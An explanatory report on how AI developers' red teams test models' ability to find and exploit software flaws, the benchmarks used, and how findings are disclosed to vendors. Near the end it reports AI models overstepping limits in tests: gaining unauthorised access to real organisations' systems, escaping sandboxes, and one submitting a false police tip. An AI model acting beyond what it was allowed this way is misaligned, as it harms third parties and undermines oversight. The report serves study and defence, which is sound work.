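# How AI developers' red teams find dangerous capabilities and warn software vendors

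## Red teams at AI developers and the usual way of reporting software flaws

A red team is a group that tests a system by acting as an attacker or misuser would. AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, employ red teams to find out what could go wrong with their products. Such a team may test whether a model can break into computers. Since 2025, this work has found thousands of real flaws in other people's software, including products of Microsoft, Google, Apple and Mozilla and the work of many volunteer projects. People whose job was to study AI have therefore had to take up the older practice of reporting flaws privately to software makers and deciding when to make them public.

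### From war games to AI models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to a Prussian army tabletop war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to test US classified systems, and companies later copied the idea. NIST, the US standards institute, now defines a red team as a group with authority to simulate adversarial attacks on an organisation's systems, according to WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026), and much of what the group does would be a crime without that authority.

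A red team in this sense attacks its own employer. *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, 2026), written by the head of Google's red teams, describes their mission as preparing organisations for real attackers. The red team tries to break in, the defenders try to detect it, and the company learns what to fix in its own systems.

A team that tests models may instead ask whether outsiders can get around a model's safeguards, or what the model would let an attacker do if the safeguards failed. Neither question requires breaking into the company's network. The two kinds of team have also worked largely separately. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. Every AI paper involved an attack on an AI component, and none of the cybersecurity papers did. The AI teams reported no scanning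 or vulnerability analysis of ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge because a real attacker goes for the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. Tests of a model's hacking ability also combine the two, since they use AI to attack ordinary software.

### Who does this work at the four companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Frontier Red Team. Logan Graham has led it since November 2022, according to what Graham (2025) told a committee of the US Congress. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes the team's mission as speeding up coordination on AI safety by producing evidence of new risks and building prototype defences. The team works on cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. It is part of Anthropic's Policy organisation, according to the job advert *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*. This is an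 unusual place for a group of engineers, and it probably explains why so much of their output addresses governments.

In 2025, the blog of Anthropic's red team covered biological risk, how much Claude helped staff to operate a robot dog, and a month in which Claude ran a small shop in the office. Staff also entered Claude in hacking competitions meant mainly for people, where it often finished in the top quarter but trailed the best human teams on the hardest problems.

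OpenAI divides the work. OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist*, another job advert, places a cyber red-team role in the company's Intelligence and Investigations team. The role is to find out what OpenAI's models could do for real attackers and whether its safeguards hold as those attackers become more skilled. The company also has a Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging when a model has become dangerous. Accounts differ on who applies those rules. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI denied. In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of cyber risk specifically, and OpenAI says they report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

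Google's AI Red Team works alongside its traditional red team, and Google says both simulate adversaries who target Google itself, from foreign states to criminals. Fabian now urges red teams to build their own attacking agents, which are AI programs that carry out a series of steps with little human help, because he expects real attackers to use them.

Microsoft's AI Red Team dates from 2018. Ray recounts in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* that it began as a conventional group of security experts and then joined forces with researchers who studied bias and other social harms. It is separate from the people who build the products, and by Microsoft's count it had tested more than 100 of them by October 2024. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced a network of outside testers and gifts to 18 university laboratories. A separate Microsoft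 laboratory, FORGE, which Infosecurity Magazine covers in *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*, handles the automated search for software flaws. Anthropic's red team looks for flaws in other people's code, but at Microsoft that work belongs to FORGE, so the name "red team" doesn't reliably show which group in a company does it.

### One flaw and the words for it

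An invented example helps explain the terms. Larch is a small program that opens photographs. It is open-source, so anyone may read its code and build it into something else. Ines, a volunteer, looks after Larch in her evenings, which makes her its **maintainer**. Northgate, a company that builds Larch into the digital picture frames it sells, is a **vendor**.

Larch fails to check one measurement in the files it opens, so anyone who sends a specially prepared photograph to a picture frame can take control of the frame. This is a **vulnerability**, which CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Here the policy is that viewing a picture must not give a stranger control of the frame, which everybody at Northgate assumed but nobody wrote down. While neither Ines nor Northgate knows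 about the flaw, it is a **zero-day**, because they have had zero days to repair it. The prepared photograph is an **exploit** because it makes practical use of the flaw. Finders often send a harmless version with their report to demonstrate the problem, and CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* gives "proof of concept" as the usual name for such an example.

A **severity rating** is a judgement of how much damage a flaw could do. Anthropic (2026) rates its own findings on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Ratings depend on who makes them. Ines might call the flaw critical because it gives away control of the device, while Northgate might rate it medium if its frames only open pictures from the owner's phone. Anthropic therefore records separate ratings from its model, the outside security firm that checked the finding, and the maintainer. Once the flaw is public, it will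 normally get a **CVE**, an identifier in a catalogue that the non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. Ines, Northgate and its customers can use the identifier to make sure they are discussing the same flaw.

Ines may write a repair, or patch, in an afternoon, but the owner of a picture frame is no safer until Northgate has put the patch into an update and the frame has installed it. Most disputes about disclosure are ultimately about that delay.

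### Silence, publication and the compromise between them

A researcher who discovers the flaw in Larch can keep quiet about it. Ines and Northgate then have no chance to fix it, and the owners stay exposed without knowing it. An attacker who finds the same flaw, or buys it from the researcher, can use it for as long as the researcher keeps quiet. People who keep quiet often do so because they intend to use the flaw or sell it.

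The researcher can instead publish all the details immediately, a practice that its supporters call full disclosure. Owners can then unplug their frames, and Northgate has a strong reason to repair the flaw quickly. But attackers learn the details at the same time as Northgate, and can use them before it has built and tested an update. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy". Schneier (2001) argued against him in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, and made the best-known version of the case six years later. He argued that secrecy protects users only if attackers cannot find the flaw on their own and companies will spend money on repairing flaws that nobody has heard of, and he believed neither was true.

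Both sides had a point, and each could cite events from 2010 in support. CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?* recounts how Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a serious Windows flaw with proof-of-concept code four days after telling Microsoft about it. That summer, the security analyst John Bambenek explained that private reporting leaves other security firms unable to build countermeasures while the vendor works on its patch. Publication, he said, helps attackers immediately but does get vendors to act.

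The third option is to tell the maintainer or vendor first and the public later. Vendors used to call this "responsible disclosure", and most of them took it to mean that the finder would tell nobody else until a patch was out, however long that took. In July 2010 Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated", which described what the parties had to do. Katie Moussouris, who wrote Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), explained that "responsible" was too subjective and had kept finders and vendors arguing. The word also implied that anyone who disagreed was irresponsible.

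The only change of substance under the new name was that finder and vendor could release details before a patch existed if attackers had already begun to use the flaw. Moussouris chose that condition because many independent observers can see whether attacks are under way, whereas nobody can agree on what is "responsible". The finder still reports the flaw privately to the vendor or to a trusted coordinator, such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed on such reports since 1988. The two sides try to agree on a timetable. The vendor repairs the flaw and tests the update, which can take longer than finders expect, since an update that fails for even 1% of Microsoft's customers fails for a great many people. Ideally, the update and the account of the flaw then appear together.

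The best argument for the norm of telling the vendor privately first is Microsoft's observation that the vast majority of customers can protect themselves only by installing an update. Schneier's reader may know how to isolate a vulnerable machine, but the owner of a digital picture frame does not. Critics complained that vendors would delay fixing flaws that were kept secret, so finders set a deadline, for many years usually 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the vendor has finished. This gives vendors time to work in private while keeping the threat of publication that supporters of full disclosure wanted. Someone else may still discover the flaw in the meantime, and that risk grows with each day of secrecy and as finding flaws gets easier. CERT/CC concedes that no formula minimises the harm, and describes the aim more modestly as reducing the attacker's advantage while the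 vendor repairs the flaw.

### How a test of a model becomes a report to a vendor

Companies were reporting flaws in each other's products long before AI was involved; Microsoft already had a programme for doing so in 2010. AI developers came to it less directly, through testing their own models. Suppose a red team wants to know whether its model can attack software. It can set the model exercises that contain planted or well-known flaws, where a success harms nobody and there is nobody to warn. But these exercises don't show how the model would do against programs that people actually use, whose flaws nobody has marked in advance. So the team tries the model on the current version of Larch. The team learns something about the model either way, but if the model succeeds, the team also has a zero-day in Ines's software.

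Red teams cannot get the positive result without finding the zero-day. Anthropic's job adverts present such work as measurement. The sample projects include pointing autonomous systems at real security problems to characterise risks. A version reposted on CareerBuilder, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team Cyber*, adds bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws, as a way to compare models with human experts.

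In early 2025 this was still a small matter. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), published that March, put models at around undergraduate level in cybersecurity, below the point at which the company would see a substantially higher risk to national security. On 9 June OpenAI published a policy for reporting flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says that its systems had already found zero-days in third-party and open-source software. OpenAI expected later models to find more of them and harder ones, and thought this would make coordinated disclosure a necessary practice. The company named no flaws and gave no count, so the announcement is better evidence of what OpenAI expected than of what it had found. Besides flaws found in tests of models, the policy covers those found in audits of open-source code that OpenAI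 relies on and those its staff come across while using other companies' products.

As expected, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). "Critical" is a danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

AI developers had borrowed from coordinated disclosure before, but to report flaws in models rather than flaws that models find in software. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic proposed that developers tell one another about significant risks they discover in their models and any remedies, and said it was trying this out with other AI companies. The proposal cites the White House commitments, which Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (2023) dates to 21 July 2023.

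Larch shows the difference. Suppose a certain phrasing gets a model to write an exploit for Larch that the model's safeguards should have prevented. The fault is in the model, so its developer has to deal with it. Rival developers have good reason to hear about it, since their models may respond to the same phrasing, but Ines can do nothing about it. She can, however, fix the missing check in Larch with a few lines of code, and rival developers have no claim to hear about that flaw before she does.

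Flaws in AI systems are also often harder to fix than ordinary software flaws. Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to protect image-recognition models from images that fool them, with little progress, whereas a small change to the code often fixes an ordinary software flaw. Some conventional flaws are also hard to fix, such as Spectre, a family of processor flaws that manufacturers can only partly contain. But a deadline works by speeding up a repair that somebody knows how to make, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that the timetable for flaws in models may have to be longer.

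## How a red team tests whether a model can attack software

A red team begins a capability test by choosing a threat. One is a criminal who wants to break into computers but can't write exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what a model might do for such a person. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a complete working exploit by morning. Another threat is a skilled attacker who waits for a patch, uses it to work out the flaw in the old version, and attacks everyone who hasn't installed the new one.

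An attacker needs a weakness and an exploit for it. Red teams usually test finding weaknesses and exploiting them separately, because models became good at the first well before the second.

### The parts of a test

A red team could use Larch, the invented photo program, for several kinds of task. In the easiest, the model gets an old version of Larch and a description of a flaw that Ines has since repaired, and has to make a photograph that triggers the flaw. CyberGym, a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common way of scoring), has 1,507 tasks of this sort. In a harder task, the model gets the photograph that crashes Larch and has to turn it into an exploit that takes control of the picture frame. The most open-ended task is to find any flaw in the current version of Larch. A team can also build an imitation of a company's network, called a cyber range, in which the model has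 to move from machine to machine until it reaches a goal such as stealing a file.

A language model only produces text, so the team connects it to a program, called a harness or scaffold, that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The model can then read code, run Larch, watch it step by step in a debugger and try again. When Anthropic looks for new flaws, it runs all this in a container (a sealed-off part of a computer) without internet access. The opening instruction is a paragraph that amounts to asking the model to find a vulnerability.

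The team also has to decide how long the model may keep trying. A time limit penalises a model whose provider runs it slowly that day, and a dollar limit penalises one whose provider charges more. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore gives every model 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one action. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets a two-hour limit, and Lee and Brumley estimate that some models completed about eight times as many turns as others in that time.

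The score also depends on the number of attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 49% for three attempts and 89% for ten. The higher figures matter for an attacker who can keep trying, but the 20% matters if a failed attempt would alert the defenders. Lee and Brumley count a flaw as exploited if any of three runs succeeds, and Wang and colleagues allow only one run, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

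Red teams check a model's claim that it has succeeded, often by hiding a secret that the model can reach only by breaking in. Lee and Brumley's grading program plants a new random value each time and rearranges the computer's memory between three repeat runs, so a model can't pass by reusing a number it saw earlier. To confirm crashes, red teams use AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, had found in Mozilla's Firefox browser, and all of them proved real.

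A model that captures the secret may have reached it through a flaw other than the one under test. To check for this, Wang and colleagues had two other AI agents read the records of successful runs. On 58 runs that people had also judged, one agent agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56.

Finally, the team compares the result with what earlier models and people can do. It can run earlier models on the same tasks, but comparisons with people are rougher. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, told Anthropic that exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Outside testers estimated that an expert would need more than ten hours to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that the model had completed. Both comparisons rely on estimates, which are weaker evidence than timing people on the same tasks.

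### Why a score can be too low or too high

Poor tools can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic found in 2025 that models without special training in cybersecurity could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines once researchers gave them a suitable toolkit. Instructions also affect results, and no single harness suits every model. In Lee and Brumley's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got partway to an exploit on 13 of 41 flaws, and on 22 when the harness reminded it to keep going and to submit what it had. The same reminders cut the figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8, and technical errors ended its runs early about three times as often.

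Wang and colleagues found that time limits hid some of Mythos Preview's ability. When they extended the limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 did no better, since it reached about 15 exploits within half an hour and then stalled, but Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours. A model may also give up too soon. Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7 exploits, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, and its records show that it often dismissed a flaw early as unusable. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and these refusals counted as failures although they don't measure its skill. Because a real attacker will try hard to make the model succeed, a red team that wants to rule out a danger has to do the same.

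A model's score can also be too high, because experts often publish explanations of old flaws and the model may have read them in training. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in the Linux operating system, the model sometimes referred to walkthroughs that other people had published. Testers can address this by using only flaws that became public after the model's training data ends, or by having the model look for zero-days, which it can't remember because nobody has described them.

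That was one reason Anthropic turned to real software in 2026. The other was that its older tests had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of exercises taken from hacking competitions, in all ten attempts. It scored 83% on CyberGym, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

### The April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's test on Firefox reused the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147. Mozilla had fixed them in version 148. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and ran five trials for each, 250 in all. Each trial started from one category, but the model could look through the others and pick the most promising crash. The model earned half marks for a controlled crash and full marks for reading a secret and copying it to another folder, which code in a web page should never be able to do.

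Mythos Preview succeeded fully 181 times and partly another 29 times. Press reports gave these results as 72.4% and 11.6%, which corresponds to a total of 250. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on the same flaws.

Almost every success counted in the 72.4% used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from, so the figure doesn't measure the share of Firefox's flaws that the model could exploit. When Anthropic reran the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, it gained full control through only four flaws. Opus 4.6 could use only one of the four, and not reliably. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which confines a web page's code even after that code has taken over the part of the browser that runs it. An attacker with only these exploits would still have to get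 past the sandbox to control a user's computer.

Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better after Anthropic removed the two most useful flaws. After reading a few records, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had chosen the right flaws but failed to exploit them, and that without them it explored the others more thoroughly. So a model can score badly partly because it recognises the best target.

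For a broader test, Anthropic used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for such software. It ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data enters the programs, and graded the worst crash in each run from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 about 100 times and level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached levels 1 and 2 a total of 595 times, a little more than double either older model's total. It also reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs, which neither older model did. The models differed much more in exploiting flaws than in causing crashes.

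The search of real operating systems and browsers started without a list of known flaws. The model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Copies of the model then examined the files, starting with the highest rated, each taking a different file so that they wouldn't all report the same flaw. Another copy read the reports and discarded those describing real but trivial flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The exploits they describe worked with all the usual defences switched on, unlike those in the Firefox test.

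Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed through decades of inspection. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain servers. Mythos Preview found that flaw and wrote the exploit without human help after the first request, while an outside company had needed to guide Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw.

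The model also looked for flaws in software whose source code is secret. It reconstructed plausible source code from the finished program, searched that code for flaws, and checked them against the original program. Anthropic did this offline and followed the rules of each vendor's bug bounty.

Mythos Preview also had limits. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, it couldn't remotely exploit any of the flaws it found. But it could use an ordinary user's account to gain full control of the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it did so by combining two, three or four flaws. It failed to write a working exploit for a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems separate. Most of the flaws the model found were still unpatched in April, so outsiders could check only a small part of what Anthropic had announced.

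Outside testing broadly supports these findings. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a significant improvement in multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* says the model couldn't reliably attack hardened networks by itself. Testers with an early version found that it could complete a cyber range that no model had finished before, but that range had no active defences and little monitoring. The same version failed on a range that imitated industrial equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. Its results were still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could process, so that limit may explain these failures as much as the model's abilities do.

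### How OpenAI's and Google's models compare

In May 2026, academic researchers published two benchmarks that tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the same tasks. Staff at the three companies commented on the design of ExploitGym and helped with access to their models, but the academics chose the method.

ExploitBench consists of 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model receives the patch, as an attacker studying the repair would, and V8 keeps its normal defences. Lee and Brumley divide the path to a full exploit into 16 steps, because scoring only whether a model triggered the flaw would not distinguish a crash from complete control of the program. Nearly all the models could reach the faulty code. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control within V8's sandbox on 16 flaws but never escaped it. Mythos Preview took complete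 control on 18 of the 41, at an average cost of about $204 a run.

GPT-5.5 took complete control through one flaw, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic a week later, reports 21 flaws for Mythos Preview, because it combines runs with and without reminders, and two for the only other model that took complete control. The gap is large on either count. One of Mythos Preview's exploits particularly impressed Lee. He had once discussed the same approach with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

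ExploitGym is broader, with 898 repaired flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. Wang and colleagues first ran the tasks with the standard defences off, then turned the defences on and repeated the tasks in which the model had succeeded.

| Model | Exploited the intended flaw, defences off | Same tasks, defences on | Broke in by any route, defences off |
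|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 18 |

The defences stopped most exploits, but far from all of those from the two strongest models. OpenAI was much closer to Anthropic here than on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, the hardest of the three areas, with 22 exploits against 12. Cheng and colleagues write that every model had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues mention an extra file of instructions for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic ran its own model's trials. The difference of 37 between the top two is probably real, but I put less weight on it than on the much larger gap between them and the other models.

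The last column matters for disclosure because a test of exploitation can turn into a search for vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview broke in through a flaw other than the one it had been given in 69 cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Some of these other flaws may have been known ones in old versions of the software. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw nearby, but in a few runs it gave up on the intended flaw as unworkable and searched for a new one.

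Cheng and colleagues also used SCONE-bench, a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They chose 12 contracts whose weaknesses became public after every model's training data ended, so that no model could have learned them in training. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also judged the model a major advance in writing exploits.

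In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but well behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) later presented five complete attacks on widely used software by an unreleased model. About two weeks after that, in November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as better at discovering vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of test environments.

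### Flaws that don't cause a crash

Most of these tests involve errors in how a program handles memory, partly because a tool can detect such errors automatically. Other flaws don't trigger an automatic warning. Suppose Larch lets people mark photographs as private, but a picture frame shows them to visitors anyway. The program runs normally but breaks a rule about its purpose. Security researchers call this kind of flaw a logic bug and the rule an invariant. Programmers often don't write these rules down, so anyone looking for the flaw must first work out what the software should do.

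Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compares four ways of using a model to find logic bugs. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms a suspicion and tests it. In informal correctness proofs, it tries to argue that the code obeys its rules and looks for where the argument fails. The other two methods add older tools. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs, and symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs lead to which behaviour.

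The researchers used 21 logic bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026, in software for databases, images and data compression. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, explains how they scored the results. The model saw the unrepaired code but not the patch, and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs. It had rediscovered a bug if any input gave a different result in the repaired and unrepaired versions. Claude Mythos 5 produced these results:

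| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Model with symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Model with fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The jump between the columns suggests that the model mainly struggled to work out the rule. Once it knew the rule, it could nearly always find the violation. The symbolic-execution result is another example of a tool understating the model's ability, since the model had spotted 13 bugs by reading the code and the tool confirmed only two.

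With code review and no hint about the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Because these were old bugs, the researchers also asked each model about them without showing it the code, to see what it might remember. The score also gives little idea of how many false reports a maintainer would receive, because one successful input out of 1,000 was enough. In separate searches, the team found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the compiler for the Rust programming language, a safety check in the Linux kernel, and Caliptra, a security component for computer chips.

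### From a test result to a decision about release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that describes the model's tests, places chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and the risk of a model acting against its developers' wishes under this policy, and covers cyber results in a separate chapter. OpenAI, by contrast, judges cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, as it did with Astra.

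Inside Anthropic, the results inform the company's judgement of the risk and its decision whether to launch. Outside evaluators contribute to both.

A worrying result can lead a developer to restrict access to the whole model, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. A developer can also sell the same model with different restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

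The safeguards can also treat some kinds of work differently from others. Anthropic distinguishes uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm, from writing exploits, which is sometimes legitimate, and searching for vulnerabilities, which often is. In April it planned to block the first group in its generally available models, and exploit writing in many or most cases. By September it allowed all Fable 5.1 users to look for flaws in source code. This fits the test results, in which the most dangerous models differed from the others in their ability to turn flaws into exploits.

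Wang and colleagues also tested how well such blocking works. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. But they used their standard prompts, whereas an attacker would try to disguise the request.

Tests for other dangers work differently. For biological weapons, Anthropic uses both trials involving people and automated scientific tasks. A model reaches the company's lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not CB-2. For autonomy, evaluators estimate how much of AI research a model could do without people. METR (2026),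 an independent evaluator, judged Mythos 5.2 on research tasks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

A cyber test on real software can reveal a specific flaw in a specific program that someone outside the company can fix. Tests for other dangerous capabilities rarely give a red team a reason to write to a vendor. If a model knows too much about pathogens, for example, its developer can restrict the model, but no vendor can make the pathogens less dangerous.

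### When a test reaches real systems

Outsiders have sometimes needed a warning because the test itself went wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) adds a fourth. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the internet. The models also lacked the cyber safeguards of released versions, which is normal in such tests.

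Anthropic found the first three cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 records of tests. That search missed a batch of records, and staff found the fourth case, from January, only in August, while collecting material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them, picked out by an initial scan, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

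AISI had a related problem when it tested Mythos 5, although it had deliberately given the model internet access. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. After these disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low".

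In October Anthropic reported that its models had taken further unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

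## From a model's finding to a confirmed report

When a test goes as planned, the model ends by claiming in writing that a program has a flaw. The claim may be wrong, or the maintainer may already know about the flaw. Someone therefore has to triage the claim before a report goes out, which means checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. Models now produce claims much faster than people can check them, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report.

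### One suspected flaw, step by step

Suppose Claude finds what looks like the missing check in Larch, Ines's photo program. Anthropic calls this a candidate, meaning any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces and nobody has verified yet. Anthropic (2026) describes two routes a candidate can take to the maintainer.

On the slower route, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw. For Larch, the firm installs the same version, opens the photograph that Claude prepared and checks whether the program fails as Claude described. If it does, the firm then decides whether the failure is a security problem. A photograph that makes Larch close may only be a nuisance, but one that lets a stranger run commands on the picture frame is certainly a vulnerability.

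The flaw may also be a duplicate. Claude may have reported the same missing check twice, from two different files, or another researcher may have told Ines about it last month. More thorough searches produce more duplicates. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) describes how the company, which sells login software, ran two models through four scanning procedures on hundreds of code repositories. Each procedure tended to find different kinds of flaw, so Okta used all four and accepted the duplicates, likely false alarms and extra triage.

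Some duplicates get through. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the company's published totals fell between October and November 2026, largely because many findings it had already reported turned out to duplicate its other findings. In June, Garrity had noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the patches for several flaws seemed to be older than Anthropic's reports. In one case, AISLE, another finder, had discovered a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

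The firm then rates the flaw's severity. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, and they matched in 88.0% of cases. Agreement was much weaker on the 302 flaws that Claude called critical. The firms agreed on 170, lowered 110 to high and put the other 22 at medium or low. Overall, Claude's rating was higher in 169 cases and lower in 56. Anthropic says this is because the firms take account of each project's own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. Garrity complained that Anthropic gives no CVSS metrics. These are answers to standard questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account, and the industry uses them to calculate a severity score. Without them, outsiders can't tell why Claude rates flaws too high.

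Once the firm has confirmed the flaw, it writes the report for the maintainer.

On the faster route, Anthropic reports findings directly to the maintainer, without the firms' check. It does this when maintainers ask for unchecked findings, as Mozilla has, but also in other cases. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic's policy for these reports, says that a human security researcher has "generally" confirmed the finding in each one. Yet by November, 63% of Anthropic's reports had gone directly to maintainers. Its own staff may have checked many of those, but the company warns that they may contain false positives.

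Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company's own staff first confirm that a finding affects security. A security engineer reviews the report before it goes out if an automated system found the flaw, and a second engineer does so if a security engineer found it. A security programme manager coordinates the disclosures, keeps the records and deals with the vendor. A member of the disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI itself uses the affected software, which lets the company protect its own systems early.

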